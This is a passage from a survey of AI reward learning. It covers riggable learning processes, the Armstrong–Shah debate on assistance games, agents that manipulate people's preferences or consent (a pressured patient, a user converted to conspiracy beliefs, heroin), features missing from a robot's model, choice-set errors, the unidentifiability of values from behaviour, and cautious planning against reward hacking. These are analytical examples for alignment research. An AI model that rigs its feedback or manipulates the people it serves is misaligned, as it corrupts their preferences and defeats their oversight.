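| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the second, it knows that either parent would say doctor, so it avoids asking and keeps half its weight on the banker reward function. Similarly, a company might avoid commissioning a safety study because it expects bad news.

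The scoring favours the counterfactual agent because its default policy defines the correct answer. If the father had been the better judge, that agent would have followed the wrong advice whenever the parents disagreed. The agent also has to predict what would have happened under a policy it never carried out. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", and cannot correct the process later.

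### Armstrong, Shah and the operation

A different proposal is to build the agent so that it has no reason to rig. An assistance game, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in earlier papers, is a game in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. The machine updates its posterior after each of the human's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know the prior, and points out that each update depends on the human's whole policy, because what an action reveals about the reward function depends on what the human would have done under other reward functions.

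In a 2020 comment on Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that an optimal policy for such a game never rigs the learning. The game's true reward function stays fixed throughout an episode, whatever the machine does. Before any action, the average of the probabilities the machine might later assign to a reward function must equal the probability it assigns now, and rigging breaks that rule.

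Shah's Alignment Newsletter illustrates the contrast with an example about fruit. A robot that finds apples easier to grasp than bananas uses a fixed rule, which infers that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that she prefers apples. If it throws away the bananas, she eats an apple and the rule raises the probability to 1. A robot that plays an assistance game optimally would not treat this as evidence, because Alice would have eaten the apple under either preference. Its probability would stay at 1/2, so it would gain nothing by throwing away the bananas. Shah argues that if designers train the robot's actions but leave the update rule fixed, the robot can learn actions that exploit errors in the rule, and that they should train both together.

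Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* with the example of a medical operation. The agent knows that an operation would help a patient but may operate only with consent. Roughly, its reward function is

R = [consent]·R_operation + [no consent]·R_no operation

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose an operation with consent is worth 10 and leaving a patient who refuses alone is worth 4. If half of patients consent after a neutral explanation and 90 percent consent under pressure, the agent expects 7 points from explaining and 9.4 from applying pressure. It knows its reward function from the start, so it has nothing to learn and no learning process to rig. It still does better by pressing the patient to agree.

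The 2020 paper shows that a designer can express any learning process as a single fixed reward function. This combined function scores each history by averaging the candidates' rewards, weighted by their final probabilities. In the child's case, it gives 10 if the chosen parent says banker and 1 if that parent says doctor. An agent that maximizes it asks the mother, as the rigging agent does. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the combined function alone whether the process behind it was riggable.

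Bayesian updating can also lead a learner to such a function. Armstrong imagines a person who would refuse heroin if asked now but would ask for more after receiving some. A learner that assumes people know their own reward function needs a candidate that fits both answers, such as

R = [asked first]·R_no heroin + [given heroin first]·R_heroin

If the second part is easier to satisfy, the agent does best by giving the drug before asking. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that a person who cooperates with the machine can warn it in advance. Armstrong accepted that this makes assistance games slightly safer than learning from observation alone, but argued that a very capable agent could already predict when people would object, so it would learn little from an actual warning.

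#### What the two agree on

Shah accepted that a complicated enough reward function can make any behaviour optimal, and that designers must therefore choose the prior and the update rule with care. He claimed only that an optimal policy does not rig learning relative to the game's own prior, and that the prior is at fault if it favours a reward function that rewards persuasion. Armstrong added a note to his post saying that he had misunderstood this point, and he agreed that rigging is impossible when the prior and the updates concern things the agent cannot influence. Both consider it unsafe to assume that people are rational and then update over all possible reward functions. Shah also conceded that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" the challenge of people who form new preferences.

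#### Where they differ

Armstrong and Shah still disagree about how much attention rigging deserves. Armstrong warns that many procedures look like Bayesian updating but can be rigged. In one example, an agent starts with equal odds that people want cake or death, then believes whatever the programmer says. He sees the unriggability test as a way to catch such procedures, and he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in the assumptions that link people's behaviour to their preferences, which the next section covers. Shah sees no reason to expect a bad prior to cause harm through rigging in particular, since maximizing the wrong reward can go wrong in many other ways.

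Shah's distinction seems right, and it makes the choice of candidate set more important. An assistance game removes the incentive to rig the learning process but does nothing about a candidate under which pressing a patient for consent is the best behaviour. Earlier experiments used around ten candidates or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports a game with about 10^400, too many for a designer to check individually for ones that reward persuasion. Shah's argument is also about optimal policies, and training in so large a game is likely to produce only an approximation of one.

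The assumption of a fixed reward function is hard to relax. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence settled before play begins, so the assistant can't influence them. The paper proves that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally.

### Excluding rewards that depend on later preferences

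Deleting every candidate whose reward depends on what the person later wants or says would delete the consent rule, and a candidate without that rule might operate on patients who refuse. It would also delete ordinary preferences. Armstrong points out that people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, so a reward function for serving meals depends on what they want at the time. A designer could rewrite that function as "keep hunger low", which leads to the same behaviour without mentioning a preference, so whether a candidate is deleted would depend on how someone wrote it.

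The screen would also keep some harmful candidates. The household robot's R1 counts only seconds and has no term for anyone's opinion. But if a parent keeps blocking the quick route, the robot can still save time by persuading the parent that close passes are harmless.

Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a model in which each of a person's possible states of mind has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change the person's state of mind. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one the agent shows him −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one 100. If the agent maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him is the best policy whenever the agent plans more than two steps ahead.

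Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this as long as he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps him believing and converts him back if he changes his mind. A therapy chatbot with this objective might encourage the unhealthy thinking that a client endorsed at the start. This scoring can also favour influence that the person comes to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent scored by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

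They compare eight objectives of this kind and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious approach, forbidding influence altogether, leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy in most of their examples. They propose a milder condition called unambiguous desirability, which requires the agent's policy to score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to hold. This condition screens policies instead of reward functions, and it permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. Armstrong's two examples, strawberries and heroin, show its drawback. The numbers below are invented, and doing nothing scores 0.

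| Influence | Score by present preferences | Score by later preferences | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson the pupil wants and later values | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Persuading someone who finds strawberries sickening to try them until they become a favourite | −1 | 5 | No |
| Giving someone heroin | −10 | 10 | No |

The condition forbids gentle persuasion about strawberries as well as heroin, although most people would accept some of that persuasion. A designer could permit it by tolerating small losses as judged by present preferences. This tolerance would still not permit treatment for addiction, which a patient may now rate at −10 and later at 10. Heroin has the same scores, so no rule based on them can permit one and forbid the other. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can be changed to make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same.

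A screen therefore needs information beyond how much the person values each outcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to use people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about what they want to care about and how their wishes may change. These would set limits, separate from the reward, on what the system may do, including how far it may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. A person could, for example, welcome new foods and rule out addictive drugs. But an agent may be able to change meta-preferences too, and the size of a shift is a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. A limit on size could block news of a fatal side effect that rightly reverses a patient's decision, yet allow a little flattery that wrongly sways a close one.

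An act alone may not show whether a system is manipulating someone. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) compares two systems that nudge a person to stand up, one because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk and the other mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules. Only the second nudge may be manipulation. According to the paper, current frameworks can't yet reliably distinguish support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

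#### Keeping education and informed consent

Designers can sometimes do better by separating what people learn from what they come to approve of. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who doesn't yet know which of several options gives the most reward and learns by trying them, while a robot that sees only the choices tries to help. The person's choices change with experience, but the reward function stays the same. A screen that treated every change of answer as a change of preference would remove candidates that describe such a person correctly. A designer can also score a tutor on an independent exam instead of on the pupil's later approval. The tutor then gains less from flattery, although it may still teach to the test.

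For consent, the designer can use the counterfactual method with a doctor's neutral explanation as the default policy. The answer the patient would have given after that explanation then determines which part of the reward function applies. In the earlier example, the agent expects 7 points whether or not it pressures the patient, so it gains nothing from pressure. But the patient must still be free to refuse on the day. Once the reward function includes that condition, the agent again gains by pressuring anyone who would have agreed after the neutral explanation but now refuses. The designer can prevent this by restricting the agent's actions, for example by letting only the doctor discuss the operation with the patient.

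## When the right reward function is missing or cannot be identified

A screen that is too strict can remove the true reward function along with the harmful ones. False answers can also remove it, and if the designer forgot a feature it depends on, it was never in the set. Even Xie and colleagues, whose method tolerates false answers, assume that the set initially contains the true reward function. If it doesn't, more answers can't add it, and they can make the learner almost certain of a wrong candidate.

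In the room with the long table, the household robot's safe route takes 40 seconds and the close pass takes 4. Suppose the true penalty for a close pass is 50, but the set contains only R1, R2 and R3, with penalties of 0, 3 and 20. Each has a probability of 1/3, and the person picks the safe route. R3 favours the close pass by 16, so the probability of this choice under R3 was one in nine million. It was even lower under R1 and R2, so the update makes R3 almost certain. Because R3 favours the close pass, the robot still passes close to the child, even in this room.

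This happens because the Bayesian update compares the candidates only with one another. Even the best candidate made the answer almost impossible, which is evidence of a fault, but rescaling the probabilities to sum to one hides that evidence. A learner that treated the answer as a strict fact would have deleted all three candidates, and the empty list would at least have revealed the fault.

### Corrections about something the robot does not represent

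Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, designed a robot that estimates how well any candidate explains a person's input and learns less when none does. The input is a physical correction. A robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm while it moves. The arm follows the trajectory with the lowest cost θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the feature totals and θ the weights. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.)

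Suppose the features include the distance to the table but not the distance to the person. She pushes the arm away from her body, and the push happens to lower the cup as well. The standard update is

θ' = θ − α·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

where ξ_R is the planned trajectory, ξ_H is the trajectory as the push bends it, and α is the step size. If the push reduces the total distance to the table by 2 and α is 0.1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.2. The arm then carries the cup lower, which she never asked for.

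The remedy relies on the idea that people don't push harder than they need to. If she had wanted the cup lower, a push straight down would have taken less effort. Bobu and colleagues measure this with

β̂ = k / (2·(‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖²))

Here u_H is the set of torques her push causes in the joints, u_H* is the lowest-effort set that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of torques, which is 7 for their arm. Suppose her push has a squared effort of 10. If the most efficient push would have needed 9, β̂ is 3.5. If it would have needed only 1, β̂ is 0.39, and she was probably correcting something other than the known features.

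To turn β̂ into a probability, the team recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and fitted one distribution of β̂ to corrections of known features and another to corrections of unknown ones. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives p, the probability that a new push concerns a known feature. The new update multiplies the standard step by a weight between 0 and 1:

w = p·exp(−θ'·ΔΦ) / [p·exp(−θ'·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)·(λ/π)^(k/2)·exp(−λ‖ΔΦ‖²)]

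where ΔΦ is the change in the features. The last term treats that change as random noise around the planned trajectory, and λ sets how narrow the noise is. Because the new weights θ' appear on both sides, a computer has to solve the equation numerically. At w = 1 the robot learns as before, and at w = 0 it ignores the push. At w = 0.1, the weight on table distance rises by 0.02 instead of 0.2.

Twelve people then tested the method on a real robot arm. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, the new method kept the arm's movement significantly closer to the desired movement than the standard update did (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly.

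Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This fits the method, which stops the robot from learning the wrong reward function but does not help it find the right one. An arm that ignores the push will still pass too close to the person.

### When a wrong candidate explains the input well

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, extends the method to full demonstrations. It keeps a joint posterior over β and the weights θ, and fixes the length of θ at 1 because doubling the weights and halving β gives the same predictions. If β is most likely below a chosen threshold for every candidate, the robot can stop and ask for clarification or discard the input.

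Twelve people guided the arm by hand from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop.

| What people were showing | Feature in the set? | What the robot concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right candidate with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from my body | No | Low confidence in every candidate |
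| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The most dangerous failure appeared with the different starting position. Some of the movements that avoided the person also stayed far from the laptop, so a known feature, distance from the laptop, seemed to fit them well in place of the missing one, distance from the person. If someone later moves the laptop, nothing in the reward learned from those demonstrations will make the arm avoid the person. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, because other people's demonstrations went straight past the laptop.

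The table task produced a milder version of the opposite error. The best movement under the robot's formula drops to table height at once and stays there, but people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked like poor attempts even though the candidate set contained the right reward function.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer hypothesis space makes a missing objective harder to detect, because almost any single input will fit some candidate reward function. It then takes much more input to show that no candidate fits all of it. Their check for a missing objective is therefore weakest when the candidates are neural networks, which are also the hardest to inspect.

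Comparisons provide less information than pushes, since a single answer contains no effort to measure. Suppose the household robot has no feature for wet floors, and a person compares two safe 10-second routes, one of which crosses a wet floor. Every candidate predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either route. If the person avoids the wet floor ten times in a row, each candidate gave that run a probability of about one in a thousand. The posterior does not change, because the answers fit every candidate equally badly. A designer has to compare the answers with the predictions to see that something is missing.

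### Teaching the missing feature

Later methods try to learn the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask for data about the missing feature when the known ones can't explain a correction. The person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls along each trace, with similar values at all the starting points and similar values at all the end points, as *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) explains. The robot adds this quantity to its reward function as a new feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) reports that the resulting reward function generalized better than one that a deep network learned directly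 from the raw state.

The robot must still detect that a feature is missing, which it can't do when the laptop serves as a proxy for the person. The new feature also enlarges the candidate set after the designer has screened it, so the designer needs to recheck any limits on the weights.

A push changes many features at once, which makes it ambiguous as a correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* addresses this by having the person move an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only that object can explain the difference. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names a feature it is unsure about and requests demonstrations of it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose comparisons. Both methods address features that earlier teaching left underspecified, but a robot can name such a feature only if it already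 represents it.

### Mistakes about what the person could have chosen

The estimate β̂ assumes that the person was free to make the most efficient push. If a shelf forced them to push sideways, the push looks like a correction of something else. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study the general problem, in which the options the learner assumes the person had (the choice set) differ from those the person actually chose from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

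The learner's formula for the chance of a choice c is

P(c | R, C) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c'))

where the sum runs over all the options c' in the choice set C. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The choice set affects only the sum, but that is enough to reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a person walks through the room where the child is. Two candidate reward functions start out equally likely, and they differ only in whether a close pass subtracts 3 points or adds 3. The routes all take equally long. One has a single close pass, another has two, and a third has none but leads through a door that the person believes is locked. The person takes the route with one close pass.

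| Close passes on the routes the robot assumes were available | Chance of the choice if a pass costs 3 | Chance if a pass earns 3 | Probability afterwards that a pass costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (correct) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A person may choose a route with one close pass because the only alternative has two. If the robot assumes that the alternative had none, it concludes that the person enjoys close passes. If it assumes that all three routes were available, it learns nothing from the choice, which is far less harmful.

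Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grids containing lava. The robot made its worst errors when the best option was only in its assumed set and that set also left out some of the person's real options. In that situation, it lost 2.06 points of true reward on average and 24.7 at worst, compared with a robot that knew the real options. When its assumed set contained all the real options plus a better one, it lost 0.23 on average and 1.6 at worst. The median loss was zero in both situations, so the averages come from a few very bad cases.

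In other circumstances, the error is neutral on average. Suppose a person would make the same choice from a short list of options as from a long one, and the robot is as likely to mistake the short list for the long one as the reverse. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then zero, because swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain. In the experiments, assuming too few options lost 0.04 points on average and assuming too many gained 0.04. Individual results varied far more than that, so a particular robot in a particular room could still do much worse than the average.

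Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, which fits the example of the locked door. But in one of their tests, a single extra option led the robot to learn a badly wrong reward function. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long one that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal.

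Comparisons have an advantage here, because the learner knows which two trajectories it showed. It still doesn't know what the person noticed in them.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate values from ways of choosing

A designer could respond to all these errors by letting the learner infer how people choose as well as what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this goes wrong unless the designer adds assumptions that no observation can supply. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. A pair is compatible if p(R) matches everything the person does.

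Suppose a person always takes the detour around the child. At least three pairs fit:

| Person | Reward for the detour | Reward for a close pass | Way of choosing | What a robot maximizing this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest reward | Takes the detour |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest reward | Passes close to the child |
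| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Always takes the detour | Either |

The same construction works for any behaviour and any reward function, since a planner can produce the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner is already given the person's behaviour in every situation, and all three pairs still fit.

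A learner that can't rule out any reward function can't limit its losses much. Suppose a robot has two actions, each worth anything from −1 to 1, so a wrong choice can lose at most 2. Tossing a coin risks an average loss of 1, and no other policy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that every policy for such a learner risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

#### Why simplicity does not help

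When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can apply p to R to produce the person's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than that behaviour. The indifferent pair needs only the behaviour plus the instruction "ignore the reward", so it is nearly as simple as possible. The anti-rational pair (−p, −R) adds two minus signs to (p, R), so the two are about equally simple.

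The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex. It has to specify human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that differ between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this pair is more complex, and their theorem holds only for programming languages that are reasonable in a sense they define.

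Examining how a person reaches a decision can help identify their reward function. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest.

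A designer who infers a reward function R from people's behavior needs further assumptions to rule out its opposite, −R. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what counts as roughly rational and which reward functions are plausible. People must share many of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher reward, which excludes an anti-rational person who chooses the lower one. Designers who relax this assumption to allow for human bias must replace it with another, or −R will again fit the behavior perfectly.

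### Whether test cases are enough

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong presented the argument to other AI safety researchers. In an introductory note, Rohin Shah calls the argument suggestive for the complexity penalties that machine learning uses in practice, but says that the proof doesn't clearly extend to them.

One commenter thought a single example ruled out the strange pairs. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The anti-rational reading implies that he wanted to be stabbed, and the indifferent reading implies that he did not care, so he thought a designer could discard both. Each further test case would remove more harmful reward functions. Some would remain, but they would make up a much smaller share of the set, and he suggested that this might be good enough.

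Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that there are a vast number of them, many simpler than the reasonable one. To reach the reasonable one, a designer would have to add so much information through test cases that it would amount to writing the function by hand. Another participant asked how anyone would know that the added assumptions were correct, or when there were enough of them. For example, a learner that assumes people are good at getting what they want may conclude that they want a disaster if their actions make one more likely.

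When asked for details, the commenter proposed a score with four parts. It gives large weights to how well the pair predicts behaviour and how simple the reward function is. It gives small weights to how much more reward the function assigns to things people do than to things they don't, and to how simple the planner is. The pair that describes an indifferent person with a fixed habit predicts behaviour perfectly, and its reward function is zero everywhere, which is as simple as possible. It therefore gets the best possible result on both heavily weighted parts, and only the other two count against it. This supports Armstrong's suspicion that such constraints become trickier once stated explicitly.

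The commenter is right that test cases are useful and that a designer need not find one exact reward function. In the household robot's first room, any penalty above six times the time weight gives safe behaviour, so the candidate set can stay large. Armstrong's comparison with writing out the whole function sets a higher standard than such a robot needs. But the observation in the sandwich example fits all the strange pairs, and the example rules them out only because we already judge that making the sandwich was sensible.

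Lowering the share of harmful candidates also does little to show that the learner will select a safe one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidates are harmful, and test cases remove 490 of them and no others. The harmful share falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent. A learner that picked at random would then have a 2 percent chance of selecting a harmful candidate, but this learner selects the one that fits the data best, which may be one of the ten that remain. Those ten passed every test the designer thought of, so they can differ from the safe candidates only in situations the tests left out. Some may even fit the data better than the true reward function does. For example, a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else fits the data perfectly, including every time the person walked too close to the child by mistake.

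## Planning cautiously over the candidates that remain

An agent can keep all the candidates that remain after the test cases and choose behaviour that is acceptable under many of them, rather than acting on only the best-fitting one. The designer then does not have to decide whether each doubtful candidate is right before the agent acts.

### Average, worst case and worst fraction

Suppose people's answers leave the household robot with probabilities of 0.5 on R1, 0.4 on R2 and 0.1 on R3, whose penalties for a close pass are 0, 3 and 20. In the first room, it again chooses between the safe 10-second route A and the 4-second route B with one close pass. The simplest rule picks the route ξ with the highest average reward:

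maximize Σ P(Rᵢ)·Rᵢ(ξ)

Route A scores −10 under all three candidates. Route B, the dangerous one, scores −4, −7 and −24, which averages −7.2, so the robot takes it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that averaging reward over the candidates is the same as planning with their average weights, so their spread has no effect. Here the average penalty is 3.2, well below the 6 that would keep the robot away from the child.

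Worst-case planning ignores the probabilities and scores each route by its lowest reward under any candidate:

maximize minᵢ Rᵢ(ξ)

Route B's worst score is −24, so the robot takes route A. R3 has only a 10 percent chance of being right, but that is enough to rule out the close pass.

An intermediate rule averages over the worst fraction of cases. In finance, this is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula that also works for a short list of candidates:

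CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)]

X is the route's reward under a randomly drawn candidate, and 1 − α is the fraction of worst cases considered. For the worst 20 percent of route B, the best σ is −7. Only R3 gives a reward below −7. It is 17 points lower and has probability 0.1, so the result is −7 − (0.1 × 17)/0.2 = −15.5.

| Rule | Route A | Route B | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
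| Average | −10 | −7.2 | B |
| Worst 60 percent | −10 | −9.3 | B |
| Worst 20 percent | −10 | −15.5 | A |
| Worst case | −10 | −24 | A |

The robot switches routes when the fraction reaches about 53 percent. People's answers don't determine the right fraction, so the designer has to choose it.

### One absurd candidate can stop the robot

We now add R4, which equals R1 except that it subtracts 1,000 points for any movement. We also assume that every candidate subtracts 60 points for standing still, which leaves the cup undelivered.

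| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −10 | −10 | −10 | −1,010 | −1,010 |
| Route B | −4 | −7 | −24 | −1,004 | −1,004 |
| Stand still | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |

An absurd candidate such as R4 can make a cautious robot both useless and dangerous. Worst-case planning keeps the robot still even if the probability of R4 is one in a billion. If the robot could not stand still, it would take route B, because R4 alone determines the worst case and does not penalize close passes.

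The other rules are less sensitive to R4. If the robot averages over all cases, it stands still only when R4 has a probability above about 5 percent. If it averages over only the worst tenth of cases, 0.5 percent is enough.

Comparisons between two trips can't separate R4 from R1, since R4 subtracts the same 1,000 points from both. Asking whether the person prefers route A to standing still would make R4 extremely unlikely, but strict worst-case planning can still reject a plan because of a single candidate, however small its probability, unless that probability is zero. The designer therefore has to delete R4, for example by requiring that route A earn more than standing still.

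Worst-case planning also depends on each candidate's zero point, which comparisons can't determine. In the original set of three, adding 30 to R3's score for every trajectory gives route A 20 and route B 6. The worst scores are then −10 for A and −7 for B, so the robot takes B, the dangerous route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point. If the designer measures every reward relative to route A's, route B scores +6, +3, −14 and +6, and adding a constant to a candidate no longer matters. Standing still scores −50 under the first three candidates, so the robot takes route A even with R4 in the set. However, the robot leaves the reference behaviour only if no candidate scores the alternative lower. A single absurd candidate could therefore keep it from taking a new safe route of 8 seconds, which would be an improvement. The designer also has to know a safe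 reference for each room.

### Balancing average reward against the worst cases

Brown and colleagues warn that a car that plans only for rare disasters may never merge onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL, maximizes a mixture:

λ·(average reward) + (1 − λ)·CVaR

With λ = 1 the agent considers only the average, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst fraction. If the household robot uses the worst 20 percent, it takes route B once λ exceeds 0.66.

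"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" tests its method, BROIL, on a factory machine that ages through four stages. Neglecting the machine usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal, and the risk grows with age. The test used 2,000 reward functions drawn from a prior. With λ = 1, which maximizes only average reward, the best policy never replaced a part. With λ = 0, which maximizes only the average over the worst 1 percent of cases, it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes in the two before it. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little average reward for much better results in the worst cases.

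A second experiment supports using a reference point. The agent saw one demonstration that stayed on the white cells of a grid and avoided the red ones, then had to plan from a corner the demonstration had not covered. When BROIL scored policies by their absolute reward in the worst 5 percent of cases, the agent took a shortcut through a red cell, even with λ = 0. Some of the sampled reward functions penalized white cells too, so a longer route also looked risky. When BROIL scored policies relative to the demonstrator, the agent avoided red cells completely at the most cautious settings.

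The calculation is a linear program, which a laptop could solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. It requires a known model of the environment and a separate method to produce the posterior. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous movement and unknown dynamics. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty in the posterior.

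### Treating the written reward function as evidence

The posterior need not come from comparisons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a reward function that a designer has written by hand, which they treat as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer tested it somewhere and kept it because it led to good behaviour there. The chance that a designer whose true weights are w* writes the weights w̃ is then

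P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β·w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ lists the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test setting, and β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over w*.

Suppose the household robot's designer tests it in a room with no child and writes R1. R1, R2 and R3 all lead to the same route there, so the choice of R1 gives no evidence about the penalty for a close pass, and all three keep their prior probabilities. A robot that takes R1 literally passes close to the child, while one that plans for the worst case over all three takes the safe route, even though its designer never thought about children.

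The exact posterior is hard to compute because it requires summing over every reward function the designer could have written and solving a planning problem for each. The team therefore used approximations, one of which treats the written reward as if the designer had supplied β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid called Lavaland and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map also contained 5 percent lava. In two simple versions, the robot that treated the written reward as evidence reliably avoided lava. One version had a lava feature that the designer had never needed. In the other, two sensors had always agreed during design, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot went to the target on which both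 sensors agreed.

Two harder versions had no lava feature, and each type of terrain instead produced 50 noisy measurements. The method still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. When the designer first used a classifier to sort every cell into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier could label a lava cell as the target, and doing so also discarded much of the evidence that the cell looked unfamiliar.

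The planner took the worst case over the sampled weights separately at each step, which worked better than taking it over the whole trajectory. At each step, a sample only has to assign low reward to one type of terrain, but over a whole trajectory the same sample may have to assign low reward to several types at once.

The robot is cautious about everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Caution also can't make up for a candidate missing from the set. In the room with the long table, R1, R2 and R3 all favour the close pass, so worst-case planning over those three still endangers the child.

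#### Asking the designer for more

Follow-up questions can reduce the need for caution. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) choose the small set of reward functions that should reveal the most, and ask the designer which one leads to the best behaviour. Because none of the options has to be good, the answers also provide information about mediocre behaviour. The method substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design in new environments. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning and spreads them over batches of environments. Using more environments should help, because questions about the child-free room alone would never reveal the penalty for a close pass.

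#### Every reward function that resembles the written one

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a much larger set. It contains every reward function whose correlation with the written one is r in the situations that a reference policy visits. They prove that a new policy improves on the reference policy's true reward by at least

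r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(D − G²)

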